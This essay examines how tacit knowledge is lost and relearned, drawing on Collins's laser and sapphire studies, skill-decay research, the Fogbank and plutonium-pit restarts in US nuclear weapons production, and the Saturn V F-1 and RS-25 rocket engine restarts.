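A few years later Collins found a case in which people had to make the device work. In early 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at a much higher pressure than earlier ones. It was neither large nor expensive, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, interviewed their members, and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had spread.

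Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded learned by visiting and telephoning a laboratory that already had one working, or by sending or receiving staff. In four of the twelve links Collins traced, somebody worked at the other laboratory for a time. Even after a visit, people often failed and visited again. It also mattered whom people asked. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

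Secrecy explains part of this. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove you did something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Researchers at competing universities answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. People in a program who wanted their successors to do well could avoid this problem by writing more open documents.

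The builders didn't know which details mattered, so frankness alone wouldn't have been enough. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gives the example of the short wire needed between a large capacitor and the laser's top electrode. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, making the wire too long for the laser to work. A visitor to a working laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode and would have built one too, even if nobody explained why.

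Builders could also be too careful. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very accurately. A British laboratory found this impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes shaped roughly using templates and a file, and an American one had built a working laser using lengths of aluminum banister rail as electrodes.

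This was field observation, and Collins acknowledged that he had chosen a case that suited his argument. The technique was new, so the builders couldn't have learned much of it in training, and the early articles were mainly claims to have been first. A later article was far more detailed and even included the manufacturers' part numbers. One American laboratory set out to follow it, but first phoned the authors to check that the tolerances were right.

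Few people will keep working from documents alone when they can call an expert, so Collins couldn't observe what determined builders would have done with nobody to call. They might have reinvented the laser, since a British defense laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. They would at least have known when they had succeeded, because the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke.

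### The ringing of sapphire

Collins's later study concerns a measurement, where success is harder to recognize. The quality factor, or Q, of a crystal indicates how slowly its vibrations die away. Physicists who build gravitational-wave detectors want mirrors with a high Q because such mirrors add less noise. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that until the summer of 1999, no one elsewhere had obtained a value above about 50 million, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures.

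In the summer of 1998 physicists from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. But the Glasgow group had seen how carefully the Russians worked and now believed them, so they persisted. They spent three weeks trying twenty ways of hanging a crystal that Checkhov had left behind, and the best Q they measured was about 20 million. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and found that this crystal wasn't as good as he had said. He returned in June 1999 with another crystal. After 90 hours in the laboratory over a week, they measured a Q of more than 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

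The Glasgow group learned mostly small things from Checkhov. The crystal hangs from a thread in a vacuum, and friction against the thread drains its energy and lowers the reading. Checkhov used a very short loop of fine silk, which he sometimes greased by running it across the bridge of his nose. The Glasgow group adopted a similar method and found that some members' skin grease worked better than others', so they recorded in their notebook whose they had used. Checkhov also saved hours by settling for a poorer vacuum in trial runs. Above all, he was patient, and would go on making tiny adjustments for days, whereas the Glasgow group used to accept a figure if several runs in one morning agreed on it.

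Some of this was already in print. The Moscow group's book recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touched the crystal, and it included a diagram with a short thread. But a reader could easily have taken the diagram as schematic, and had no way of knowing how much grease was enough or how long to keep trying. Collins suggests that experimenters publish how many attempts a result took at first and how many it still takes. A program about to close could add such figures to its archive with almost no effort.

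In July 1999 an Australian group briefly mentioned that it had repeated the Russian result independently, using tungsten wire, so the visits weren't the only possible route. Checkhov probably saved the Glasgow group a good deal of time, though how much is unknown.

### Replacing people and stopping practice

Collins couldn't choose which laboratories got a visit, so those that did may have differed from the others in other ways. Argote, Aven and Kush (2018), in *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory*, ran a controlled experiment on a related problem, losing one member of a team. They recruited 109 groups of four from a university's pool of volunteers and had each group build a small computer program with an unfamiliar tool. After the groups had practiced for half an hour, the researchers replaced one member of some groups with a newcomer. Each newcomer got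 the same training materials as the person who had left, but had missed the practice and didn't know the group.

The effect of a replacement depended on who could send messages to whom. A replacement added about 0.7 errors to the finished program in groups where everybody could message everybody, but removed about 1.6 in groups where all messages went through one central member. Programs averaged about two errors across all groups. The increase of 0.7 could easily be chance, but the difference between the two arrangements was statistically significant. Argote and colleagues think that members who could all talk to one another had divided the work to suit themselves, in a way a newcomer couldn't see, while in the centralized groups a newcomer's role was obvious and the group could benefit from a new perspective.

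In a 2007 experiment, Lewis and colleagues found that groups with one new member did worse than both stable groups and groups whose membership had changed completely. The old members tended to ignore what the newcomer could offer and expected them to fill the departed member's role. A restarted program with a handful of veterans might have the same trouble. But the groups had practiced together for only half an hour, so the results may not apply to people who have worked together for ten years.

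People also lose skills if they stay in place but stop practicing. *Procedural skill retention and decay* bases its half-lives on 1,344 measurements of how performance changed between the end of training and a later test. With each month of disuse, the loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations for accuracy and 0.06 for speed, so people would lose roughly one standard deviation of accuracy in a year. An earlier version of the same analysis, Tatel's *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023), estimated that people lose everything they gained from training within one to two and a half years. Tatel counted only tests in which people had to perform the task, since someone who can still recite a procedure may no longer be able to carry it out. In one study Tatel cites, only 5 percent of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years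 after they first qualified.

The decline may be less steady in ordinary jobs. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results from research relevant to workplaces, found a moderate average loss (an effect size of 0.38) and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap. Extending the monthly rates over decades would be unsound, because after a few years they would imply that people were worse than before they had any training.

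### Designs, devices and long gaps

The Livermore physicists designed a bomb using library sources, while experienced laser physicists couldn't get a far simpler device to work from the literature. The most likely reason is that the first group only had to produce a design, while the second had to build something that worked. A designer can specify a part's shape and move on, but a builder has to make the part, connect it to the others and find out why the whole device doesn't work, and the documents seldom cover every way it can fail. An archive should therefore be much more useful to a program that needs only its old design back than to one that needs a working product.

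The comparison is loose. Livermore controlled what its participants could read and whom they could talk to, but it ran the exercise only once, with one team and no comparison group. Collins observed physicists at their normal work. The turnover experiment had proper controls, but its teams worked together for only about an hour.

None of these studies covers a gap of decades. Postdoctoral appointments and research grants last a few years at most, and volunteers are hard to find again after that. A true experiment would also have to stop everyone else from practicing the skill during the gap. The atomic bomb was almost twenty years old when Dobson and Pipkorn started reading, but the weapons laboratories were still operating, and working bomb designers answered their questions. Western physicists failed to match the sapphire result for about as long, but the Moscow group still knew how to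 do it, and Checkhov could travel to show them.

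## Fogbank and plutonium pits: restarting nuclear weapons production

American nuclear weapons plants have been through several production gaps lasting decades, which is longer than experiments can cover. The plants stopped making various materials and parts around the end of the Cold War, and the government later wanted to produce some of them again. The best-documented restart involves Fogbank, the code name for a classified material in some American warheads. People often cite it as a case of a country forgetting how to make its own weapons. Plutonium pits, the cores of the warheads, are a useful comparison because their makers left detailed records, yet restarting production has taken much longer.

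### Making Fogbank again

Workers at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank in the 1980s. In the early 1990s, after the plants finished making the W88 warhead, the government decided to end production and dismantle the Fogbank plant. According to an official statement in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), nobody was then planning to refurbish the W76, an older submarine warhead. But after nuclear testing ended, the government chose to keep its old warheads for another 20 to 30 years by replacing worn parts, and the W76 needed new Fogbank.

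The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the warheads, began the W76 program in 2000. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the NNSA knew from the start that Fogbank was one of the program's biggest risks. The NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant, which had made test quantities, was still standing.

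The agency had a sensible plan. It would open a new plant by March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process before it needed Fogbank for warheads. Staff would practice in the pilot plant during construction, and the agency would also look into an alternative material that was easier to make.

The new plant opened about a year late. Y-12 hadn't built a manufacturing facility in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. The contractor and the agency also disagreed about which safety rules applied. Late in the project, the agency insisted on stricter ones, so the contractor had to install equipment that could withstand earthquakes and severe weather. The manager of the W76 program foresaw the delay but had no authority over the construction project.

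The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, when the agency moved the money to refurbishing two other weapons. The agency paid for more work there in 2004, once it expected the new plant to be late. From this work the staff learned that certain techniques greatly affected the quality of the product, and they adjusted the process. They still did less work at the pilot plant than the agency had originally planned.

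The agency had dropped the alternative material in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Yet it had warned in its own review of an earlier refurbishment program that having made something once often didn't guarantee being able to make it again. Its better reasons were that computer simulations at the time couldn't show conclusively that a substitute would behave the same way, and that the Navy wanted Fogbank because it had worked in nuclear tests.

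In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished W76 was due, the agency found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It declared a "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for the design laboratories and the factories. It also went back to the alternative material, because simulations had improved. The agency still finished its first refurbished W76 a year late, in September 2008. It later said it had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008.

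### An impurity that nobody had noticed

Los Alamos explained the bad batches in a 2009 article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". The original process depended on an impurity, but the people who ran it in the 1980s didn't know that the impurity mattered. The new staff's modern cleaning removed it, which made the product worse. Once they understood this, they could make sure that the impurity was present. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* later brought the article to wider notice.

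The agency's thin records made the job harder, but better records might not have prevented this problem, because the team making Fogbank in the 1980s didn't know the impurity mattered. They could have documented every step and still left it out, or listed it as a contaminant to remove. Stored samples of the original ingredients might have been more useful than documents, since they would have contained the impurity whether or not anyone had noticed it.

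Fogbank is therefore an odd, though common, example of lost tacit knowledge, because the retired workers never had the missing knowledge. Even if the agency had brought all of them back, they could not have named the cause, though they might have shortened the search by remembering how things used to be done. The closest parallel is Collins's laser builders, who got the short wire right by copying the whole arrangement of a working laser. The old Fogbank plant also had a working arrangement, but the government dismantled it.

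A plant that never closes can have the same problem. Even without the halt, someone at Y-12 would probably have improved the cleaning eventually, and the Fogbank would have come out bad. But the staff would have been making good material until that one change, so they would have had a good idea where to look for the cause. After the halt, the building, the equipment, the cleaning and most of the staff were all new at the same time, and any of them could have been at fault.

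The agency found the fault without a nuclear explosion, because the bad batches failed ordinary quality checks. That is somewhat reassuring, but such checks cover only the properties that somebody thought to specify, and the impurity showed that the original makers didn't fully understand their product. The NNSA said in 2009 that the new Fogbank met its design requirements and was "as good as, if not better than, the original", but nobody has detonated a warhead containing it. The current makers do know that the impurity matters, which the original makers did not know.

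### What the $69 million paid for

GAO put the cost of the Fogbank trouble at $69 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration spent $22 million of this on solving the production problems and $23 million on developing the alternative material. The remaining $24 million, more than a third of the total, paid to keep Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, on standby in fiscal 2008 while another plant relearned how to make Fogbank. Pantex had been due to start assembling refurbished W76 warheads in September 2007, and the standby cost included keeping up the skills of the technicians who would do this work.

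These sums are small relative to the program's cost. The agency's cost baseline for the W76 in 2008 was $2,927 million, so the overrun was about 2.4 percent of it, and the production problems alone came to less than 1 percent. The baseline isn't very reliable, because the agency kept changing both the number of warheads it planned to refurbish and its accounting rules. It was $2.1 billion in fiscal 2004, $6.2 billion in 2005 and $2.7 billion in 2006, and one year's figure included a share of forklift operators' pay. Depending on the year, the overrun was between about 1 and 3 percent of the baseline.

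The $69 million covers only what the agency spent because things went wrong, not the full cost of regaining Fogbank. It leaves out everything the agency had always expected to pay for, including the new plant, the planned work in the pilot plant and the training of new staff. The price of the plant is uncertain. A footnote in the Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* (2009) notes that the Washington Post put it at $23 million, but GAO gives the same figure for the alternative material, so the newspaper may have confused the two.

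The overrun also leaves out the Navy's costs. The Navy had expected to start putting refurbished warheads on its submarines in April 2008. When they didn't arrive, it had to replace aging parts in the old ones. The agency then planned to make more warheads each year to catch up, which would take more resources and leave less room for further mistakes.

Without the price of the plant or the original cost of developing Fogbank, nobody can calculate a restart cost ratio in money, so the dates are more helpful. The agency took about eight years to get from its decision to good Fogbank, but for most of that time it had no plant to make it in. It had estimated that perfecting the process would take two years after the plant opened. The plant opened in about March 2006, and by the agency's account good production began in spring 2008, about two years later. The relearning therefore took roughly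 as long as the agency had predicted, although it required an emergency effort. GAO similarly observes that the one-year delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the one-year delay to the program.

### Forgetting or mismanagement

By the summer of 2009, people were arguing about what the Fogbank trouble meant, and much of the argument was really about whether the United States should build new warheads.

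GAO said the NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material", but mostly blamed weak management. The agency had identified the risk and drawn up a good plan, then failed to carry it out. In a December 2008 letter to GAO, the NNSA said it generally agreed with the findings and admitted that its funding decisions had hurt one weapon's risk-reduction plan.

By August 2009 the agency had changed its tone. In published answers to questions about Fogbank, it denied that it had lost the recipe or forgotten how to make the material. It said it had simply needed to create a new production capacity from scratch, with the expected difficulties. But it conceded that many experienced people had retired and that this "further complicated the task".

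The denial and GAO's finding may both be more or less true, since "recipe" can mean different things. The agency could have had a written recipe and followed it correctly, and the Fogbank would still have failed because the recipe didn't mention the impurity. In that sense the agency hadn't forgotten anything. But in March 2007 it could not make good Fogbank, as it had in the 1980s, and that loss of ability is organizational forgetting by any reasonable definition.

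Journalists tended to emphasize the loss of skill. In *Program to refurbish aging nuclear warheads faces setbacks* (2009), Ralph Vartabedian of the Los Angeles Times linked the delay to long-standing worries that expertise was disappearing as Cold War scientists retired. An NNSA spokesman told him that the agency had not lost its crucial skills, but that keeping experienced weapons scientists and training new ones was "an ongoing concern".

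Arms control groups disputed this reading. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009) argued that GAO had shown bad management, not an erosion of expertise. Later that summer, the Center objected to a Washington Post article that used Fogbank to cast doubt on the policy of refurbishing old warheads. It suspected that Senator Jon Kyl would use the affair to promote what it called a "new weapons, new facilities" agenda. Nuclear Watch New Mexico similarly complained that people had used Fogbank to argue for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a proposed new design, when the old program only needed the agency to give Fogbank some priority.

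The groups were right that Fogbank doesn't rule out refurbishment, since the agency eventually got its material. The case is also a weak argument for new warheads. A new design might avoid materials that are hard to make, but the same agency would have to develop it and build the factories, and GAO said the agency's record raised questions about whether it could.

The groups overreach in treating mismanagement as an alternative explanation to lost knowledge. Better management would have opened the plant on time and kept the pilot plant busy. The staff would still have had to discover the impurity, because nobody knew about it, but they would have made their bad batches a year earlier, when these mattered less. Management determined how serious the consequences of the lost knowledge were, but it didn't cause the loss, unless one counts the decision in the early 1990s to close the plant without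 keeping better records.

Each party also had something to gain from its version. The agency wanted Congress and the Navy to trust it, and the arms control groups wanted to stop a new warhead. GAO is more neutral, but its job is to examine management, and auditors who look for failures usually find some. Some basic facts were also disputed. In May 2009 the agency had still not delivered a refurbished W76 to the Navy, and the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, insisted that Fogbank was still the reason. The agency denied this, and the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis was very skeptical of it in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*.

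### Living off old stock

A halted program can sometimes put off restarting production by reusing material it made earlier. The agency did this with the B61 bomb, which it was refurbishing at about the same time as the W76. The bomb needed a material that the agency no longer made. The agency at first believed it could reuse old material, but tests suggested that it couldn't. It then tried to develop a better substitute, but the effort failed and added $11 million to the cost. The military then dropped the requirement that had ruled out the old material, and the agency recovered enough of it by dismantling bombs that were being retired.

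This solution depended on luck. Factory officials said they could not have finished on time if the military had not also cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds. Old stock also runs out. The Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) reports that Y-12 can again make a specialized alloy for warheads, after two decades of relying on a limited supply made years earlier. Experts from Los Alamos and Livermore checked the manufacturing process and the finished alloy before the NNSA gave its approval. The weapons complex has now restarted production of at least two materials after gaps of roughly twenty years, and both times it had people who could judge the result.

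### Plutonium pits, which left better records

The Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado made thousands of pits before production stopped in 1989. The United States has not made significant numbers since, so most of the pits in the arsenal are at least 30 years old, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024).

Rocky Flats left detailed records of its work, which the Fogbank program lacked. Jason Kritter, who runs the records division at Los Alamos National Laboratory, writes that the Rocky Flats teams "documented every process in detail" and that the laboratory still uses these records. Kritter has a professional interest in the value of records and doesn't say which mistakes these have prevented. Still, if poor documentation were the main obstacle to restarting a weapons program, pit production should have been much easier to restart than Fogbank production.

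They haven't been. Since 2018 the NNSA has planned to make 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and another 50 a year at a new plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The law and the military require it to be able to make at least 80 a year by 2030, but officials told Congress in 2022 that they would not manage this, as GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023) records. The schedule has continued to slip:

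| Goal | Target | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First production pit at Los Alamos | Fiscal 2024 | Reached in late 2024 |
| 10 pits for the arsenal in one year | Fiscal 2024 by law, fiscal 2025 in the agency's plan | Output classified |
| 30 pits in one year | Fiscal 2026 by law | Output classified |
| Capacity for 80 pits a year | 2030 | Savannah River plant not due until September 2035 |

The agency's plan for the first pits comes from a Defense Daily report on GAO's findings. The yearly numbers in the law come from The Washington Times (2025), which asked the agency whether it had met them. A spokesman declined to answer because the figures are classified. The best public indication of output is therefore Energy Secretary Chris Wright's statement to a congressional committee in April 2026 that Los Alamos had "just begun" pit production (Salem, 2026, in *EnergySec*). He wanted 100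 pits during the current administration and 80 a year by 2030.

Because the second plant is so far behind, Los Alamos would have to make nearly all of these pits. *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Liang, 2026) describes a February 2026 agency memo that calls for Los Alamos to make 60 pits a year by the end of 2028, twice the earlier goal, and for the facility to be able to increase production to 100. Los Alamos would have less than three years to go from just starting production to making 60 pits a year.

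The costs have also grown. In 2023 GAO found at least $18 billion to $24 billion in potential costs for the whole 80-pit capability in the agency's budget documents. In October 2026 the agency set an official budget of $23.5 billion for the main building at Savannah River alone, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). As of April 2026 the agency had no full estimate of the program's lifetime cost, although GAO had asked for one three years earlier and the law had required it by July 2025. The agency expected to have one in December 2026.

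### Lost buildings and lost knowledge

The evidence suggests that restarting pit production will take the United States decades and tens of billions of dollars mostly because the agency has to replace Rocky Flats, a very large and dangerous factory that no longer exists. Relearning what its workers knew appears to be a smaller part of the problem.

Los Alamos made its first production pit in a plutonium facility it already had, more than ten years before the Savannah River plant is due to open, so its staff evidently know enough to make one. Making 30 or 60 a year takes more equipment, and GAO's explanations for the delays in installing it, as Liang reports them, have little to do with skill. NNSA had put its resources into finishing the first pit, and it had trouble buying gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. At Savannah River, NNSA wrote in its fiscal 2025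 evaluation, quoted by the campaign group SRS Watch, that the contractor "underperformed" in carrying out the project.

A rough comparison with the agency's other building projects suggests that most of the trouble with pits probably isn't due to lost production skill. Y-12 still makes uranium parts for warheads, so it has kept that skill, yet the main building of its new uranium plant is about six years late and will cost $7.45 billion, up from an estimate of $4.73 billion. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found that overruns on the agency's major projects had more than doubled in two years, from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion. These totals leave out projects without an approved budget, which then included Savannah River's main building. The usual causes of the overruns were poor project management by contractors, poor work by their suppliers, and higher prices.

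But building a nuclear factory is itself a skill that an organization can lose. The Fogbank plant was Y-12's first new manufacturing facility in 30 years, and GAO thought the lack of recent experience with construction and safety rules had made problems more likely. If GAO was right, the weapons complex had lost knowledge of how to build plants rather than how to run them, and even a complete archive of production records would not have helped.

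It is unclear how much of the poor construction record comes from lost knowledge. GAO put the Energy Department's management of its contractors on its list of high-risk programs in 1990, only a year after Rocky Flats stopped making pits, so the department may never have managed contractors very well. It has also been slow to learn from its mistakes. After Fogbank, GAO recommended that managers of new plants coordinate with the warhead programs that would depend on those plants. GAO eventually closed that recommendation as not implemented, and said that similar problems affected nearly every material and component in a warhead, including pits.

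Lack of skill could still limit pit production at Los Alamos once the equipment is in place. Brian Albright, a senior physicist there, says that more than half of the laboratory's staff, not just its pit workers, have been there for less than five years, which makes it harder to mentor people and pass on knowledge. Making one good pit with everyone's attention on it is also different from making one every week. Outsiders can't tell how many of the pits Los Alamos makes are good enough to use, because the output is secret.

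The slow restart matters less the longer the old pits last. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, cite a study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, which found that the plutonium is aging slowly and has not aged enough to cast doubt on the weapons' present performance. They accuse the agency of compromising safety to solve a problem that doesn't exist. The agency says it needs new pits to maintain the arsenal. If the old pits will last for several more decades, the agency could build its factories and train its workers more slowly, which it could not do with Fogbank once it had promised the Navy a delivery date.

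## The Saturn V and its engines

The Saturn V, the three-stage rocket that carried astronauts to the Moon, flew 13 times between 1967 and 1973. NASA then turned to the reusable Space Shuttle, and nobody has built a Saturn V since. Unlike the weapons plants, the company that made the Saturn V's engines tried to record what its workers knew before they left. About twenty years later, it estimated the cost of restarting engine production. NASA never ordered that restart, but it later restarted production of the Shuttle's main engine, which provides an actual cost to compare with the estimate.

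### Whether NASA lost the blueprints

Paul Shawcross, of NASA's inspector general's office, said in 2000 that the Saturn V blueprints were on microfilm at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, and that the federal archives in Georgia had 2,900 cubic feet of Saturn documents. He was responding to the story that NASA had lost the plans. That story comes largely from John Lewis, who wrote in his 1996 book *Mining the Sky* that he had looked for them without success. According to Moon Hoax Debunked's *How is it possible that the Saturn V blueprints have been lost?*, people who think the landings were faked later used this as evidence of a cover-up.

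That answer was too reassuring. The Space Review's article drew on the Georgia records and on visits to archives at Marshall and three other places. The records ran to hundreds of thousands of pages but had considerable gaps, and none of the archives had anything close to a complete set of blueprints.

No one ever assembled a complete set of the Saturn V's paperwork. Boeing built the first stage and North American built the second. They didn't share their detailed papers with each other, and NASA didn't collect them when the program closed. Much of the paperwork has since disappeared, but NASA never had most of the papers it supposedly lost.

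By the mid-1970s the tooling had also been scrapped, and the skills that went with it had been hard to acquire. The lower stages were ten meters across. When work on them began, welders could barely make nearly flawless seams several dozen centimeters long, but the Saturn needed seams of several dozen meters. Long welds warped the metal, so the contractors kept adjusting their methods until the seams passed inspection, and they had to retrain even experienced welders.

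Shawcross thought suppliers would be a bigger obstacle than drawings. A forum thread, *Why are there no Saturn 5 rocket plans?*, quotes him as saying the real problem was "the hundreds of thousands of parts that are simply not manufactured any more". A builder could still look at the three complete original rockets on public display.

### Recording what the engine builders knew

Five of Rocketdyne's F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V. NASA thought the engines were the part it was most likely to want again. In the late 1960s Rocketdyne began the F-1 Production Knowledge Retention Program, which eventually filled twenty volumes on subjects such as valves, electrical cables and engine assembly.

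Rocketdyne also taped interviews with the people who designed and built the engines, asking which parts were hard to make and what tricks they had picked up. Such interviews are a sensible way to save what Collins calls relational knowledge, which people could describe but usually don't. They work less well for manual skills such as welding, and they can't save anything the workers did without realizing it.

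The program also kept hardware. Five engines went into storage at a NASA factory in New Orleans, and ten more were attached to rocket stages on display. If the notes and tapes left out some feature, a later engineer could look for it on a surviving engine. The makers of Fogbank left no equivalent. But nobody has tried to build an F-1 from this archive, so how good it is remains a matter of opinion.

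### The 1992 estimate

NASA considered the F-1 again around 1990, while studying a return to the Moon. In 1992 Rocketdyne studied what it would take to produce the F-1A, a version with about 20 percent more thrust that it had already tested on two engines. Rocketdyne's *Advanced Transportation System Studies* (2000) describes how the planners looked for parts that would have to change because a material was obsolete, safety or environmental rules were stricter, or a better process now existed. The new engine would therefore have been equivalent to the original rather than an exact copy.

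Rocketdyne also counted 248 employees with F-1 experience in engineering, quality control or manufacturing, and another 76 who had retired but were available. That is a lot of veterans for an engine that had last flown 19 years earlier, and many of them had presumably worked on other rocket engines in the meantime.

Nearly a third of the estimated $315 million would have bought four test engines and a spare. Excluding their cost lowers the restart cost ratio from about 18 percent to about 12 percent.

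One reason for the low ratio is that a restart would not have had to repeat the original team's failures. Early F-1s tended to explode on the test stand because the burning propellant began to swirl thousands of times a second. The engineers solved this by attaching metal baffles to the plate that sprayed fuel into the combustion chamber. Finding an arrangement that worked took a lot of testing, but anyone with an old engine can now see it.

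However, the estimate apparently omitted the test stands. It also covered only the engine, the best-documented part of the rocket, so the ratio for a whole Saturn V would surely have been higher. Rocketdyne hoped to sell the engines, which gave it a reason to keep the estimate low.

Rocketdyne expected each engine to cost $15 million, but only if NASA ordered at least 40 of them at a rate of 10 to 12 a year, enough for about two Saturn V first stages a year. The minimum order would have cost $600 million, almost twice as much as the restart itself. NASA had no approved program that needed so many engines, and a smaller order would have raised the price of each one.

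### Taking an F-1 apart

Twenty years later NASA was developing a new heavy rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), and considering large kerosene-burning engines for its boosters. Nobody at Marshall had real experience with engines of that kind and size. Two young engineers there, Nick Case and Erin Betts, got permission to take apart an F-1 that had been meant for the canceled Apollo 19 mission and had spent decades in storage.

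The special tools for taking the engine apart were gone, so a contractor scanned its outside with patterned light, and the team used the scans to make new tools. For one awkward bolt, they printed an adapter from metal powder in less than half a day. They then scanned every part as it came off and built a complete computer model of the engine.

The drawings didn't show how the team's engine differed from the design. Workers had built each F-1 by hand, with thousands of welds, and each had quirks that nobody had written down. On the fuel-spraying plate, the team found a place where someone had started drilling a hole in the wrong spot, then stopped and drilled it in the right one. The original builders had accepted the plate and would have flown it. Betts said that the team wanted to learn which imperfections an engine could tolerate. The weapons plants kept asking the bomb designers the same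 question about nicks and scratches.

Engineers also could not learn from the drawings why the baffles were laid out as they were. R.H. Coates, a senior engineer on the project, described the layout as trial and error. Nobody in the 1960s knew whether it was the best one, and fewer baffles would have left room for more fuel holes and so more power. The original builders could not have passed this knowledge on because they never had it, as with the impurity in Fogbank. Modern engineers could try to work out the best layout by simulation.

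In early 2013 the team also fired an F-1 gas generator, a small rocket that drives the engine's fuel pumps. They didn't fire a full F-1 because the old test stand at Marshall had been converted to other uses and the engine would probably have broken windows all over Huntsville. They took the generator from a second engine, which had been on display at the Smithsonian, and replaced its rotted seals, which took some chemistry because plastics had changed so much since the 1960s. The generator worked in all of the first 11 firings, the longest of which lasted 30 seconds. A project member quoted in SpaceNews said they were collecting data that nobody had gathered in the original tests.

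These tests showed that a 1960s part still worked, but they did not show that anyone could make a new one. They are better evidence that newcomers can learn how an old engine works. A few engineers who had never worked on an F-1 came to understand it well with some advice from Rocketdyne veterans, and in one respect they had better measurements than its designers.

The work also had a possible use on NASA's SLS rocket. Dynetics, a Huntsville company, had teamed up with Rocketdyne to propose a new booster for the SLS based on the F-1. Spaceflight Now reported the companies' estimate that the new booster would let the rocket lift about 20 metric tons more than it could with solid-fuel boosters, but NASA stayed with solid fuel.

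### Engines that did go back into production

In a 1992 study, Rocketdyne cited the Delta rocket's engine as a precedent for restarting F-1A production. The company had stopped making the Delta engine in 1968 and reopened the line in 1989. That 21-year gap is about as long as the F-1A's would have been, so the precedent is encouraging, but Rocketdyne was making a sales case. Delta was also a smaller rocket that kept flying during the gap, so people at Rocketdyne probably never stopped working with similar engines.

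Rocketdyne later claimed a second success with the J-2, the engine of the Saturn V's upper stages, saying in 2012 that it had put a Saturn-era engine back into production. Vilja and Levack (1993), in *Advanced transportation system studies, technical area 3. Alternate propulsion subsystem concepts*, had found no significant technical obstacle to making an improved J-2 again. But NASA spent $1.4 billion developing the new version, called the J-2X, which is a lot for a restart. The J-2X is better described as a new engine derived from the J-2, and the government canceled the rocket it was for.

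The RS-25, the Space Shuttle's main engine, provides much better evidence. NASA reused the engines after each flight, so it needed only 46 of them. Production stopped well before the Shuttle retired in 2011, but crews kept overhauling the existing engines. The Space Review reasoned in about 2006 that restarting production would cost Rocketdyne little, since overhauls used many of the same people and facilities.

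NASA tested this prediction when it chose the RS-25 for the SLS, which throws away four engines on every flight. It had 16 old engines, enough for four flights, and in November 2015 it hired Rocketdyne, by then part of Aerojet Rocketdyne, to make more. NASASpaceflight's *NASA defends decision to restart RS-25 production, rejects alternatives* (2016) reported an estimate of $1.5 billion for six engines, including the restart. NASA's internal auditors gave the actual contract values in the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Management of the Space Launch System Booster and Engine Contracts* (2023):

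| Work on the first six new engines | Cost | Contractor's fee |
|---|---|---|
| Reopening the line and supply chain, redesign and recertification | $799.2 million | $86.3 million |
| Materials | $354.6 million | $29.5 million |
| Production | $437.7 million | $51.9 million |
| Total | $1,591.5 million | $167.7 million |

The total is about $1.76 billion, or 17 percent above the estimate. The first line of the table, about $886 million, is the closest to a restart cost, and it is far more than The Space Review expected. It is also about twice Rocketdyne's F-1A estimate in 2005 dollars, though later inflation accounts for some of the difference. The RS-25 figure overstates the cost of making the old engine again, because it includes a redesign to make the engine cheaper and slightly more powerful, but it still suggests the 1992 estimate was optimistic.

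The work was slow as well. NASA put the first new engine on a test stand in February 2025, and L3Harris (2025), which now owns the business, announced the engine's first firing that June, nearly ten years after the contract began. The original engineers had started work in 1972 and flown the engine in 1981. The new engines have yet to fly, so the restart cost ratio, measured in time, is already above one. But the ratio reflects urgency more than difficulty, because NASA had four flights' worth of old engines to use up first, while the original team was working on a spacecraft that couldn't fly without theirs.

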